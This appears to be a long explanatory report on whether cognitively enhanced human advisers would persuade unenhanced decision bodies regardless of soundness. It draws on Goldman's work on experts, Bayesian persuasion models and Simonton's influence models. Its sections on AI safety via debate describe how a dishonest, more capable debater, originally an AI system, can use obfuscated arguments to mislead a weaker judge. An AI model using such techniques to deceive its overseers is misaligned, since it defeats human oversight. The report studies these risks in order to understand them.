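# Whether Cognitively Enhanced Advisers Would Persuade Unenhanced Decision-Makers Regardless of Soundness

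## The proposal that enhanced people advise and unenhanced people decide

Human intelligence amplification means using genetic or other technical methods to raise people's intelligence well beyond the level they would otherwise have reached. Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence will escape human control propose it as a remedy, because today's researchers do not know how to make such systems safe and more intelligent researchers might. In a cautious version of the proposal, enhanced people study the problem and recommend a course of action, and unenhanced people decide whether to take it. An *enhanced adviser* has no power except to persuade, and the *decision body*, which might be a legislature, a regulator or the board of a research institute, can always refuse.

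The decision body's power to refuse plans is useful only if it rejects the bad ones. An adviser far abler than its members might persuade them to accept a mistaken plan as easily as a correct one, in which case requiring their consent would delay plans without screening out mistaken ones. Nobody can yet run an experiment to settle this, because no such advisers exist.

### What enhancement would involve

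Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI safety before he turned to enhancement, has written much of the recent case for it. His *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) describes strong amplification as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, which would take an average person to genius or a genius to world-class genius. ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification; "X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss.) His earlier *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) set a stricter target of seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. An average person who gained 30 points would have an IQ of about 130, like plenty of people who presumably already sit on expert committees, whereas there is nobody at seven standard deviations to compare an adviser with.

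The method he favours, germline engineering, gives a future child a genome rich in variants associated with high intelligence. The alternatives include editing genes in adult brains, linking brains or parts of a brain electrically, transplanting neurons, and emulating a brain on a computer. He derives the 50-point figure for the germline method from existing genetic scores, which explain a little over 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. Such a score correlates with IQ at roughly one third (the square root of the variance explained), so a genome ten standard deviations above average on the score should produce an IQ a little over three standard deviations above average. Beren Millidge distrusts this kind of extrapolation. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), he points out that very few people are that far out in the distribution, so geneticists cannot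 measure what the variants do there.

Anyone enhanced before birth would also have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) on whether the technology could arrive in time estimates that this would take at least 15 or 20 years. Millidge expects another 15 to 30 years to pass before anyone can use the methods on a large scale, and so expects the first substantial results in about 40 or 50 years. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for them to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen sees no clear route to a large effect and guesses that finding one would take decades. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, set aside an estimated $2–4 million in 2026 for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", reasoning that smarter humans could keep pace with AI. Benson-Tilsen, who helps recommend grants in that round, told applicants in *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) that the governance of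 enhancement was an open subject, and that he suspected it would stay hard to study until the technology was closer.

### Why its advocates want it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that the alignment problem (how to build an AI system that reliably pursues the aims its makers intend) has a solution, but that today's researchers are nowhere near it. They also think a researcher's belief that he has found the solution is poor evidence that he has, just as alchemists' belief that they could turn lead into gold was poor evidence that they could. In most sciences a failed experiment corrects the scientist, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failure with a superintelligent machine to kill everyone. They also oppose handing the work to AI,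 because a system able to solve the problem would be able to do great harm, and nobody could check its answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might do better, because they might catch themselves rationalising and might learn to expect success only when they were going to succeed. They present this only as a hope, and nobody has yet met such a mind. They want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, so that a large number of enhanced researchers would have years or decades to work. Benson-Tilsen hopes that, besides finding a technical solution, enhanced people might find ways to keep a ban on dangerous AI in force or improve how societies make decisions.

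This argument also raises a problem for the cautious version, because if people of ordinary ability cannot tell a working solution from an appealing one when they think of it themselves, it is not obvious how they would tell when someone cleverer presents it. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, and if the adviser supplies a mathematical proof, a patient reader or a computer program may be able to verify each line. But much of the advice could not be checked this way. An adviser might judge that a proposed design will stay safe once the system becomes more capable than anything yet tested, or that a line of research is too dangerous to continue. Benson-Tilsen argues that most of the important problems in alignment show up only in AI with fully general intelligence, which researchers cannot yet study, and that experiments therefore give little relevant information. If he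 is right, a decision body would have to take part of the recommendation on trust, with no early failures to learn from.

### Why one might leave the decision with others anyway

An adviser can know the right answer and still want something else. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this is a serious obstacle. They argue that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, so there is no major "human alignment" problem like the one AI poses. They accept that it would still be difficult, in the ordinary ways, to get one person to act faithfully for another, and that this would matter more than usual for a group charged with creating superintelligence. They expect those difficulties to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed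 incentives. They also call it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab.

Two of the three conditions fit badly with the method Benson-Tilsen thinks most likely to work. Nobody can observe altruism in a person before birth, and germline engineering fixes the genetic part of the gain all at once. An institution could still choose altruistic people from among enhanced adults, and parents could raise the level modestly in each generation, though that would take much longer. Even then, the people choosing would be unenhanced and would judge by what they could see, and an able candidate would know what they were looking for. Much therefore depends on the design of the institution, and one option is to keep the decision out of the advisers' hands.

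Millidge takes nearly the opposite view of human motives. He thinks enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI systems, because people already have drives for status and power, some already scheme and betray, and power tends to corrupt. Developers can read at least part of an AI system's reasoning, copy the system, test it repeatedly and restore an earlier version, none of which they can do with a person. He imagines a society that produces millions of enhanced people and comes to depend on them for its science and economy, so any conclusion about a dozen advisers who hold no office must be weaker than his. The point about monitoring still applies to such advisers, because a decision body can see only the reasons they offer, not their private ones.

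Philosophers have proposed controlling who gets the enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023), start from Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's worry that a morally corrupt minority would apply enhanced abilities to weapons of mass destruction. They would at first offer cognitive enhancement, under regulation, only to researchers trying to develop safe moral enhancement. Later, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement first. Benson-Tilsen considers restricted access largely unworkable and ethically fraught, and assumes that enhancement would be open to all. If he is right, nobody could rely on screening people before they were enhanced, and the division between enhanced advisers and unenhanced deciders might last only until the enhanced children were old enough to stand for office.

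His *HIA and X-risk part 2* contains the fullest list of ways the arrangement could go wrong, although he compiled it out of concern that enhanced people would hasten the building of dangerous AI. Several items bear directly on advice. Enhanced people would fall outside the range that society is used to, so society would be worse at noticing when they are mistaken, overconfident or lying. An early cohort might form a close community whose members make the same errors and express the same views, and so check each other less. The public might trust enhanced people's judgement more than it deserved, and so might the enhanced people themselves. They might also be especially able to persuade society, wrongly, to let them build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI whose general reasoning ability matches or exceeds a human's.

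Benson-Tilsen describes the exercise as a broad search for anything that could in principle convince him that enhancement is a mistake. He considers many of the reasons, as he presents them, untrue or misleadingly put, though some give him pause, and he attaches no probabilities. The list is useful as a set of hypotheses from someone with no motive to exaggerate them, but it is not evidence that any of them is true. The item about speaking with one voice deserves more than its brief mention, because the natural remedy for an expert one cannot follow is to consult a second expert, and that fails if the second shares the first one's blind spots.

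### Three ways to be convincing

A *persuasion asymmetry* is a gap in ability that lets one party change another's beliefs more than the other can resist or check. Enhancement could produce one in at least three ways, each of which needs separate evidence.

*Skill in argument* is the ability to build a strong case, answer objections before anyone raises them and, if necessary, draw attention away from the weak step. *Audience modelling* means predicting what a particular listener believes, wants and will find convincing, and shaping the case to fit. An adviser with this ability could persuade a committee without saying anything false, by choosing which true things to tell each member. Benson-Tilsen's broad definition of intelligence includes empathy and political charisma as well as mathematics and engineering, but not kindness or conscientiousness. An enhancement that fully succeeded by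 that definition would strengthen the abilities used in audience modelling without specifically strengthening the traits that restrain its misuse. In practice, he says, developers would aim at IQ because they can measure it, and how much persuasive ability would rise with IQ is a separate question.

*Prestige* is deference given freely to someone believed to be unusually able or successful. It takes effect before the adviser speaks, and it depends on what listeners believe about the enhancement, so it could operate even if the enhancement had failed. Benson-Tilsen counts one form of it as a benefit in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Under the heading "Proof by Intimidation", he argues that AI developers would find it harder to carry on if a great many obviously smarter people were telling them to stop. He expects those people to reach that view more or less independently and to be right,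 in which case the deference does good. The developers would face the same pressure if the smarter people were wrong. The essay's first reason for favouring enhancement, "Partly, it's because Yudkowsky says so", is a small example of prestige at work among clever people.

All three can help people reach the truth. A skilled arguer explains well, a good model of the audience helps the adviser see where listeners will get lost, and a high reputation is often deserved. A precaution against one may also have no effect on the others. For example, withholding an adviser's name from the decision body removes the influence of prestige but does nothing about a misleading argument.

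### What would count as failure

If enhanced advisers are right more often than other people, a sensible decision body will accept their advice more often, so a high acceptance rate does not show that they persuade regardless of soundness. *Sound advice* is correct and serves the decision body's own aims, whether or not it convinces. Advice can be unsound because the adviser has made an honest mistake, or because the adviser has the facts right but is pursuing some other end. Checking the facts will not expose the second kind. The relevant measure is *discrimination*, which is how much more often a decision body accepts sound advice than unsound advice. A body that accepts 95 per cent of sound recommendations and 90 per cent of unsound ones has a discrimination of five percentage points, while one that accepts 70 per cent of sound recommendations and 20 per cent of unsound ones has a discrimination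 of fifty.

A decision-making body that cannot tell sound advice from unsound at all is no safeguard, however often it accepts advice. If it accepts everything, the advisers are governing, and if it refuses everything, they cannot mislead it but it gains nothing from their enhancement. More plausibly, its ability to tell sound advice from unsound would shrink without disappearing. Ministers already act on specialist advice that they cannot check, so the fair comparison is with how well decision-making bodies judge advice from ordinary experts. How well a body needs to judge advice also depends on how often the advice is unsound.

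### Evidence that can stand in for the missing kind

Nobody can observe an enhanced adviser, so the evidence has to come from situations that resemble the arrangement in some ways. Mathematical models can show when a weaker judge could in principle get the truth out of a stronger party, but not whether a real committee would meet those conditions. Studies of existing people can show whether more intelligent people are also more persuasive, though only over a range that stops far short of seven standard deviations.

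Experiments come closest to measuring how well people tell sound advice from unsound advice, because the experimenter knows which answer is right. In some, the persuader has a large advantage over the judge, usually from extra information or a machine's speed. These studies show what a large asymmetry can do when judges have little at stake, but not whether differences in human intelligence would create one. Other experiments isolate the effect of prestige by varying a speaker's apparent authority while keeping the advice the same, though a title assigned for half an hour is a weak substitute for a reputation built over years.

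Evidence on the slower effects comes from the record of real institutions. Oversight bodies are sometimes captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests or share the outlook of those they oversee. Their histories cover the long working relationships that experiments leave out, but the influence of money and career prospects is hard to separate from that of persuasion. Episodes in which eminent scientists advised governments involve real prestige and real stakes, but they are few, and people remember them partly because of how they turned out. Trials of safeguards, such as procedures that guarantee an opponent a hearing, can measure how far a remedy restores decision-makers' ability to tell sound advice from unsound. In most of these trials the opponent is about as able as the adviser, and a decision body could arrange that only by finding enhanced people willing to argue the other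 side.

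## What theory says about judging someone more capable than oneself

If an adviser convinces a decision-making body, that is evidence that the advice is good only if bad advice would have been less likely to convince it. A short calculation shows how strong the evidence is, and most of the theory about experts, persuasion and debate concerns the inputs to that calculation.

### What a convincing argument is worth

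Suppose that a share *p* of an adviser's recommendations is sound, that sound advice convinces the body with probability *a*, and that unsound advice convinces it with probability *b*. Of everything the adviser recommends, the body accepts a fraction *pa* that is sound and a fraction (1 − *p*)*b* that is not. The sound share of what it accepts is therefore

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose an ordinary adviser is right half the time, and convinces the body in 90 per cent of cases when she is right and 30 per cent when she is wrong. Out of 100 recommendations, the body accepts 45 sound ones and 15 unsound ones, so 75 per cent of what it accepts is sound. Suppose a far more persuasive adviser is also right half the time, but convinces the body in 95 per cent of cases when she is right and 90 per cent when she is wrong. The body then accepts 47.5 sound recommendations and 45 unsound ones,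 so the sound share is 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it accepted all her advice without hearing her case.

The same formula is easier to read as odds. The odds that accepted advice is sound equal the odds before the body was convinced, multiplied by *a*/*b*. That ratio is 3 for the first adviser and about 1.06 for the second. As *b* approaches *a*, the ratio approaches 1. When the two are equal, the body learns nothing from being convinced and can rely only on its prior trust in the adviser.

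An adviser who is right more often can make up for this. If about 74 per cent of the second adviser's recommendations are sound, then 75 per cent of her accepted plans will be sound, the same share as for the first adviser. But because the body accepts nearly everything she recommends, it still accepts about 23 unsound plans per 100 recommendations, compared with 15 from the first adviser. To match that number, she would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time. Where a single bad plan could be fatal, the number of unsound plans accepted matters more than the share of accepted plans that are unsound.

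Advocates of enhancement expect *p* to rise, and they may well be right. But there is reason to expect *b* to rise too, even if the adviser has no special gift for rhetoric. A very able adviser discards the plans whose flaws she can see, so the remaining flaws are ones she missed, and less able people will probably miss them too. The formula does not specify how *a* and *b* depend on the gap in intelligence between speaker and listener. Dean Keith Simonton's models of influence cover this.

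### Goldman's five sources of evidence

If arguments carry little information, the body needs another way to estimate how far to trust the adviser. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert can justifiably choose between two experts who disagree. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. He listed five possible sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and past track records.

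Goldman thinks experts' arguments rarely help a novice directly in deciding whom to believe. Much of an expert's case consists of what he calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot determine, and the novice also struggles to tell how strongly they support the conclusion. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice can infer indirectly that the first has greater expertise and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman stresses that this indicator is not conclusive. He gives even less weight to speed and fluency, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

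Winning a debate suggests that the winner is more capable, and it suggests that she is right only because more capable people are more likely to be right. Both inferences are weaker when the winner is an enhanced adviser. She would probably outargue an unenhanced critic whichever of them was right, so her win mostly confirms what the decision-makers already knew, that she is the more capable of the two. Her ability also makes her answer more likely to be right only if she is trying to give the right answer, and the decision-makers cannot assume that she is if her aims might differ from theirs.

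The value of the second source, agreement among experts, depends on how the others came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence to the guru's word, because they would have agreed with him even if he had been wrong. If a second expert endorses 80 per cent of the first expert's true beliefs and 80 per cent of her false ones, the endorsement adds no evidence either. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The arithmetic is the same as for a convincing argument, with the second expert's rates of agreement in place of *a* and *b*. The second expert's agreement counts as support only if he is more likely to agree when the first is right than when she is wrong, either because he reached the view independently or because he looked hard for objections to her reasons.

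Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of people who hold a view is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions holds in general. He argues that the formal proof of the principle rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion might be informative if, for example, he had chosen his leader on good grounds. This would help a decision body only if some of the people who agreed with the enhanced adviser could really tell good advisers from bad. If the first enhanced people grew up together and learnt from each other, as Benson-Tilsen fears, agreement among ten of them might be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

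Third parties' appraisals raise a similar difficulty. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because an authority certifies trainees who have mastered the methods and facts that the authority considers fundamental. Unenhanced examiners could certify that an adviser had mastered everything the examiners knew, which would help screen out frauds, but they could not grade her on problems they could not solve. Enhanced examiners could, but the decision-makers would then have to decide whether to trust those examiners.

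Information about interests is more useful, since a person can find out who pays for an argument without understanding it. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of cancer-drug studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A decision body could require enhanced advisers to disclose their income and affiliations like anyone else. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the novice then has no unbiased expert to compare with. Enhanced people might all benefit if society relied more on them, and disclosure forms would not show which of their judgements that interest had affected.

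Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Almost nobody in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can check. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must have some special knowledge or method, and the novice can conclude this without knowing what the method is. The same goes for a mechanic who repairs the car or a doctor whose patients recover. An enhanced adviser could acquire such a record, and unenhanced decision-makers could check it however large the gap in ability.

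A track record helps only if it bears on the question at hand. To be 95 per cent confident that an adviser's error rate is below 1 per cent, a body would need about 300 independent recommendations without a failure. An adviser might manage that in engineering or medicine, but in alignment, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a wrong answer on the decisive question would leave no chance to try again. An adviser pursuing an aim of her own would also have good reason to be reliable on the 300 questions the body could check.

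Other philosophers doubt that the project can succeed even for ordinary experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling a dispute by assessing the subject themselves, but denies that assessing the experts' reliability will dependably lead them to a better-justified judgement. Goldman himself called the novice's situation often daunting, but rejected outright scepticism, mainly because track records exist.

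### Moving a perfectly rational judge

Goldman's novice struggles because he cannot assess the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), considers a listener who can, and finds that a persuader could still get his way much of the time.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask an expert witness), and must by law report the full result honestly. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30 per cent if the investigation always revealed the truth.

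The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

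The formula for accepted advice gives the same answer. With *p* at 30 per cent, *a* at 1 and *b* at 3/7, exactly half of the accepted accusations are sound, the lowest share this judge will tolerate. The prosecutor gets twice the conviction rate that the plain truth would have given him, but the investigation does not make the judge more accurate. Without it she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants, and with it she is right about the 30 guilty ones and 40 of the innocent ones, which is also 70.

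An adviser who designed the safety tests for a proposed AI system would be in the prosecutor's position, even if she reported every result. A decision body that sets a high standard of proof leaves her less room to sway it through her choice of tests. In the model, if the judge refused to convict below 90 per cent certainty, the prosecutor could get only about 3 innocent defendants convicted alongside the 30 guilty ones. But a high standard will also lead the body to reject sound plans whose supporting evidence falls short.

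To exploit the judge this precisely, the prosecutor must know what she believes. If he designed his investigation assuming she thought 30 per cent of defendants were guilty, but she actually thought 28 per cent were, an incriminating result would leave her just under 48 per cent sure of guilt, and she would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who, unlike the judge, does not know the prior probability of guilt. An enhanced adviser unusually good at audience modelling would be more like the original prosecutor, who knows exactly how much doubt he can leave.

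The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model is idealised in the other direction. She reasons perfectly and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, so seeing the result never makes her decisions worse on average. A real committee that mistook a slanted investigation for a neutral one could decide less accurately than if it had seen nothing.

### Scepticism and competing advocates

Advisers often already hold the evidence and choose what to show. If they can withhold facts but cannot falsify them, a sceptical listener can respond effectively by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. Suppose a plan has undergone ten tests and the adviser reports only some of the results. If the body treats every unreported test as a failure, the adviser gains by reporting each test that the plan passed, so the body can correctly infer that the plan failed the others.

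*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that scepticism may be enough to bring out all the relevant information, without a competing advocate, if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated, well informed about the relevant variables and aware of what the interested party wants. A body facing an enhanced adviser would often not be well informed enough. It can assume the worst about a missing test only if it knows that such a test exists, and part of an enhanced adviser's value would lie in thinking of considerations that had occurred to nobody else. *Strategic Argumentation* covers a related case, in which the decision-maker can verify each argument but not how many arguments there are. A biased expert then always exaggerates the case for the option he prefers but still discloses some arguments against it, so admitting a few drawbacks does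 not show that he is being candid.

Milgrom and Roberts found that the traditional remedy of hearing the other side does not in general protect a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or badly informed. It can do so if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, neither competition nor sophisticated scepticism is enough alone, but the two together are. In later work on competition, Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one condition for full disclosure as the requirement that some party want the truth known, whatever it is. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, studied persuaders who can run independent experiments and for whom one's gain from what is revealed is the other's loss. With only two possible states of the world, the truth comes out in every equilibrium as long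 as at least one persuader cares what is revealed.

These results support appointing an opponent, provided that someone capable enough has a reason to reveal each inconvenient truth. Two enhanced advisers competing for the same research budget would expose the flaws in each other's plans. But both might benefit if enhanced advisers as a group were given more authority, in which case neither would gain by arguing against it.

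### Why debate might favour the truth

In the economists' models the facts are verifiable, so nobody can lie. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for a human to judge between AI systems, meant to work even when the systems can lie and are far more capable than the judge. Two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's lies.

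"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing before a judge about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed everything relevant to the choice, but she does not have to, because each debater picks the most damaging reply available, and she only has to follow one of the many possible sequences of arguments. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot evaluate a champion's move, but can watch two champions play the game out and count the score.

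The mathematical version replaces the judge with an algorithm that has a manageable running time, meaning one that grows as a polynomial in the length of the question. On its own, the algorithm can answer the questions in the class P. If a single speaker gives it an answer with evidence it can check, it can handle the questions in the class NP, which includes P. If an opponent may reply, the first speaker wins only if there is some statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge finds in her favour. Each further round adds another "some statement" or "every reply". When the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, perfect play in the debate settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

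Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can manage. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. She must also state how many are in the lower half of that range and how many are in the upper half, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two figures must be false, and Bob names a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to add and do that one test, and Alice can be sure of not being caught only if she gives the true total at the start.

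Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies. The case for debate between real speakers before a human judge rests on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim also concerns debaters of similar ability. If an enhanced adviser argued against an unenhanced critic, refuting a lie would have to be easier than lying by enough to offset their difference in ability.

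### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could expose Alice because he could count primes himself and tell which half of the range was wrong. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters, largely on physics problems, and improved the rules to deal with evasion and ambiguity. But they reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater, unlike Bob, would find very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

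Barnes and Christiano illustrate this problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number far too large to factor by known methods. The honest debater offers a proof that the number has smaller factors, based on a test that detects this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some value *X* and asserts that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but she would have to factor the number to say which. Her opponent can likewise claim that one of the steps in her proof must be wrong, although he cannot tell which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn that one problem is much harder than the other. But they could build less conspicuous versions for every physics question they had been studying.

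A dishonest debater does not need to be a genius to build a misleading argument. He picks a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports his answer, and repeats. After enough repetitions he has either arrived at something true or collected a stock of false but plausible premises that he can use to defend almost anything. If an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a one in ten chance of finding it.

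An honest argument can look just like an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano note that an expert can justifiably be 90 per cent confident about many more questions than she can argue, in reasonable time, in steps that a layperson can verify. She thinks with concepts that the layperson lacks, and trusts them partly from experience. Spelling everything out for a lay judge makes the argument long, and a long argument needs near-certainty at each step. If each of 60 independent steps is 99 per cent likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 55 per cent. An enhanced adviser would presumably have more such concepts and find them harder to convey. Even if she argued honestly, her case might therefore resemble an obfuscated one more closely than an ordinary expert's would, so the body could not treat length and difficulty as signs of bad faith.

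Theorists have made some progress since then. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, addressed a weakness in the original framework, which assumed that the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In their protocols the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. An unenhanced critic would want this kind of guarantee against an enhanced adviser, but it applies to computations that follow precise rules, and a judgement about which research is too dangerous to continue is not such a computation. When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, presented a new protocol called prover-estimator debate, it still identified obfuscated arguments as an obstacle to existing recursive debates, in which the debaters keep breaking a problem into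 smaller ones.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Irving and other colleagues (2025) listed further conditions for debate to justify trusting an AI research agent. Good performance in the debate must imply that the system is mostly honest, and the setting in which people use it must tolerate some errors. Decisions about superintelligence seem least likely to meet the condition of tolerating errors. They presented the case as a sketch with open research problems. How much debate helps human judges in practice has to be tested experimentally. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports one such experiment but leaves obfuscated arguments to future tests on harder questions.

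### Refusing to be argued into things

A listener who cannot tell good arguments from bad can decline to act on either. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) calls this "epistemic learned helplessness" in an essay of that name, first published in 2013. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of accepting a valid argument's conclusion even when it is unwelcome. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that it would be a terrible idea for people to do this. He thought he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person, and he knew that he was just as vulnerable outside his own subjects. If someone gives him a good argument that historians are quite wrong about how the Early Bronze Age worked, he will say that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

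Alexander defends this policy as correct reasoning from probabilities, and the formula supports this. If a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, then *a* equals *b*, the argument is no evidence, and he should keep his earlier opinion. The policy protects people against cranks and swindlers, and it would protect a decision body equally well against an enhanced adviser's skill in argument. People don't need to be clever to follow it, as long as they can recognise which subjects are beyond them.

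The body must still decide, and what it should do depends on its starting opinion of the adviser. Alexander starts with a very low opinion of writers who think Venus was a comet, so for him ignoring their argument means rejecting their conclusion. But a body might start with a very high opinion of an adviser with an excellent record. Ignoring her arguments would then mean following her recommendations without hearing the reasons for them, which would protect the body against her rhetoric but not against her mistakes.

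A cautious body might instead refuse any recommendation it cannot assess. If 90 per cent of the adviser's plans are sound, and an unsound plan does three times as much harm as a sound one does good, refusing 100 of them forgoes 90 units of benefit to avoid 30 units of harm. If an unsound plan does a hundred times as much harm, refusal avoids 1,000 units and is clearly right. Both calculations are based on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless, which proponents of enhancement deny. If the present course of AI development ends in disaster, a sound plan that the body rejected might have prevented it. A body that always refused would also never learn which rejected plans would have worked, so the adviser could never build the track record that might have changed its mind.

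## Whether more intelligent people are more persuasive

Clever people find arguments quickly but can also be hard to follow, so raising an adviser's intelligence would not obviously make her more persuasive. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton built both tendencies into four models that predict a person's influence over a group from her IQ. He summarises the predictions in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his publications. Antonakis, House and Simonton set out the reasoning step by step and tested it on managers in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017).

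### Simonton's four models

In the models, IQs follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 16. In the simplest model, people follow anyone more intelligent than they are, because they expect that person to be better at solving problems. A person with an IQ of 100 outranks 50 per cent of the population, a person with 116 outranks 84 per cent, and a person with 132 outranks 98 per cent. Each 16-point step above the mean adds less influence than the one before, and beyond about 120 extra intelligence makes almost no difference, though it never reduces influence.

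In this model, a speaker's influence depends on how many people she surpasses, not how far she surpasses them. An adviser seven standard deviations above the mean would therefore have practically the same influence as one at three, who already outranks 99.9 per cent of people.

The second model adds a limit on comprehension. If a listener's IQ is more than about 16 points below the speaker's, he cannot follow her, and she has no influence over him. She influences only people between her own level and 16 points below it. That range contains the most people, 38 per cent of the population, when it is centred on the average and runs from 92 to 108. A speaker's influence therefore peaks at an IQ of 108 and falls on either side.

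The third model adds critics. Anyone more intelligent than the speaker might challenge her and look more competent, so the model subtracts those people from the ones she can reach. If *z* is the number of standard deviations by which she exceeds the mean, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the population below her, her net influence is

[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)].

The first bracket is the share of people who are less intelligent than she is but can still follow her, and the second is the share who are more intelligent. The expression peaks at *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19, which is an IQ of 119.

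| Speaker's IQ | Less intelligent than she is | Less intelligent, but able to follow her | More intelligent than she is | Net influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50% | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 69% | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 88% | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 132 | 98% | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 148 | 99.9% | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

The fourth model uses the group's average IQ instead of the population's. In a group with a mean IQ of 110, the most influential person would have an IQ of about 129. The best gap between leader and followers is 8 to 20 points, depending on the version of the model. The gap is smaller if the group mostly wants social and emotional support, and larger if it mostly wants a job done.

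On this account, a regulator whose members had an average IQ of 120 would listen most readily to someone with an IQ of about 139. An adviser seven standard deviations above the population mean would have an IQ of 212 on the same scale. She would face no cleverer critics unless the regulator brought in other enhanced people. But the comprehension limit, taken literally, implies that only about one person in a billion could follow her, or about eight people alive today.

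That would be a different failure from the one people worry about with enhanced advisers. She would persuade the committee of nothing, good or bad, so *a* and *b* in the earlier formula would both be close to zero. Simonton's models predict only how much influence a person has, not whether she has more of it when she is right.

### The test on managers

Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 mid-level leaders working in 30 countries, most of them at seven multinational companies. About eight people anonymously rated each leader on a questionnaire about leadership behaviour. Most were subordinates, and the rest were peers and the leader's boss. For practical reasons, only 171 of the leaders took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 12-minute test of general intelligence. The analysis controlled for personality, age, sex, and differences between companies, countries and years.

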